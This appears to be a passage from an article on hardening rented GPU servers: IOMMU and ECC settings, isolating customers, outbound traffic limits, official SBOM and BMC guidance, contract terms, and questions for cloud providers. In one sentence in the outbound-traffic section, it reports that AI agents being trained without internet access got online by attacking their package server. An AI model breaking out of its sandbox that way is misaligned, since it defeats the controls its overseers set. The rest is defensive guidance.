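| Switch on the IOMMU | Direct access from the GPU to most of the host's memory | A restart and some transfer speed |
| Switch on error correction (ECC) | Most attacks that flip bits | About 6% of memory and 3% to 10% of speed on an RTX A6000 |
| Limit outbound traffic | Theft of data and remote control after a break-in | Blocked downloads, and a local package server to run |

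Separating customers gives the most protection but is also the most expensive option. Eight customers who each need a quarter of a GPU fit on two shared cards, but they need eight cards if each gets a virtual machine with a whole GPU. A provider might do this only for customers it knows little about. In tests by Nanos and colleagues, the container escape gave them root on a virtual machine but no access beyond it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, so the result shows that it adds an obstacle for an attacker, but not that it would stop one.

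Restricting access to device files is the quickest measure. The December flaw required this access, as many driver flaws do, and a web server or backup program on a GPU machine doesn't need it. The restriction doesn't protect against a customer who needs to use the GPU. In its rules for researchers who report flaws through the platform Intigriti, NVIDIA states that GPUs are "not namespace-aware". Namespaces are the Linux feature that gives each container its own view of the system. NVIDIA adds that it does not claim its toolkit hides the GPU's state from a container that has access to the device.

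Enabling the IOMMU in the server's startup settings isn't enough, because Linux has a faster mode in which devices that belong to the host bypass the IOMMU's checks, and many performance guides recommend it. The stricter mode can interfere with direct transfers between GPUs, so it needs testing. GPUBreach got past the IOMMU and GPUThor got past error correction, but both protections still stop easier attacks.

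Limits on outbound traffic make it harder for attackers to benefit from a break-in and create a record, though they don't prevent the break-in itself. At NHN Cloud, a rule allowing only approved destinations might have blocked the suspicious traffic from customers' servers or raised an alarm earlier. However, the permitted routes then become targets. Nanos and colleagues recount that in May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training without internet access got online by attacking the server that supplied their software packages.

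### Official guidance

Governments have published more on software supply chains in general than on accelerators. In August 2025, CISA issued a draft update to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a product and their versions. A month later, CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and partner agencies in other countries urged wider use of SBOMs. An SBOM for server firmware would show customers at once whether a BMC contains AMI's MegaRAC software. Many MegaRAC customers had to find this out from their server makers.

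The Australian Signals Directorate's October 2025 guidance on AI supply chains covers hardware as well as data, models and software. The most practical official guidance on BMCs is still the June 2023 document from the NSA and CISA. It advises operators to put the controllers on their own isolated network, replace default passwords, check for firmware updates routinely and monitor the firmware's integrity. The UAE and German notices on NVIDIA's flaws raise awareness of them, but mostly relay the vendor's bulletins without helping readers decide what to fix first.

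### Contract terms worth asking for

A large buyer can write its security requirements into the contract. Nanos and colleagues note that leading AI labs insist on renting whole physical machines and generally give the provider only read access to the labs' systems. A customer who rents eight GPUs has to choose its provider more carefully.

| Term | What to ask for | Can a small customer get it? |
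|---|---|---|
| Notice deadline | A message within a fixed number of hours after the supplier learns of an exploited flaw | Rarely, though a provider may accept a deadline for incidents that affect the customer's own data |
| Support period | A written end date for driver and firmware updates | Usually, if the customer asks before buying |
| Component list | An SBOM for the BMC, the GPU firmware and the driver, renewed with each release | Sometimes, more often from a server maker than from a cloud |
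| Security contact | A named person and a maximum time for a reply | A monitored address, yes; a named person, only with paid support |
| Right to test | Written permission to test the customer's own machines and publish the results after a fix | Often on hardware it owns, seldom on shared servers |

NVIDIA tells server makers to report flaws to their NVIDIA programme manager, and everyone else to write to a general address. According to NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Response*, companies that pay for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, its supported software package, can go through its support staff, who pass security reports to the product security team. Among the smaller GPU clouds, Nanos and colleagues knew of only one, Together, that pays researchers for reporting flaws. The others offered at most a contact address in a standard file on their websites.

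If a small customer can get only one of these terms, the support period is probably the most valuable, because it costs the supplier little to grant and a breach is easy to prove. Small organisations can also act together. A university consortium that buys for 20 members can ask for terms that no member could get alone, and OSG already passes warnings on to its members. For hardware sold in the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act will give every customer some of these protections from December 2027.

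### Questions for a cloud provider

The customer should first establish who controls the driver. If it rents a virtual machine with a whole GPU, updating the driver is normally its own job, even if the provider supplied the original image. If it rents containers, a managed cluster or a share of a GPU, at least part of the job belongs to the provider. These questions are then worth asking in writing:

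1. Which driver branch and exact version do the machines that run our work use today?
2. On what dates did you install the fixes for NVIDIA's September and December 2026 bulletins on the first machine and on the last?
3. Do you start testing when a driver comes out or when the bulletin does?
4. Do other customers' containers share a kernel with ours, and could you give us a virtual machine or a whole server instead?
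5. Can a customer's machine reach the BMC network, and do you reinstall the system and check the firmware before the next customer gets the server?
6. Do you receive private notice from NVIDIA or AMD, and how will you tell us about a flaw that affected us?

The second question is the hardest to answer with a general assurance. A provider that keeps an inventory can look up the dates, and one that can't give them may not know which of its machines still need the update. Customers can check some answers themselves by running nvidia-smi, which works inside most GPU containers and reports the host's driver version. SemiAnalysis also offers a free tool that compares the software on a rented machine with versions that have known flaws.

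Complaints can work even for customers with little bargaining power. Nanos and colleagues gave providers 90 days to deal with their findings, and all of them met the deadline. Within a week, one provider fixed a flaw that exposed a national intelligence agency's information. A second provider, whose cluster let one customer run code on another's machines, needed several reminders over a few months. But the testers could warn the slower providers' customers and investors, which gave them more influence than a small customer has.
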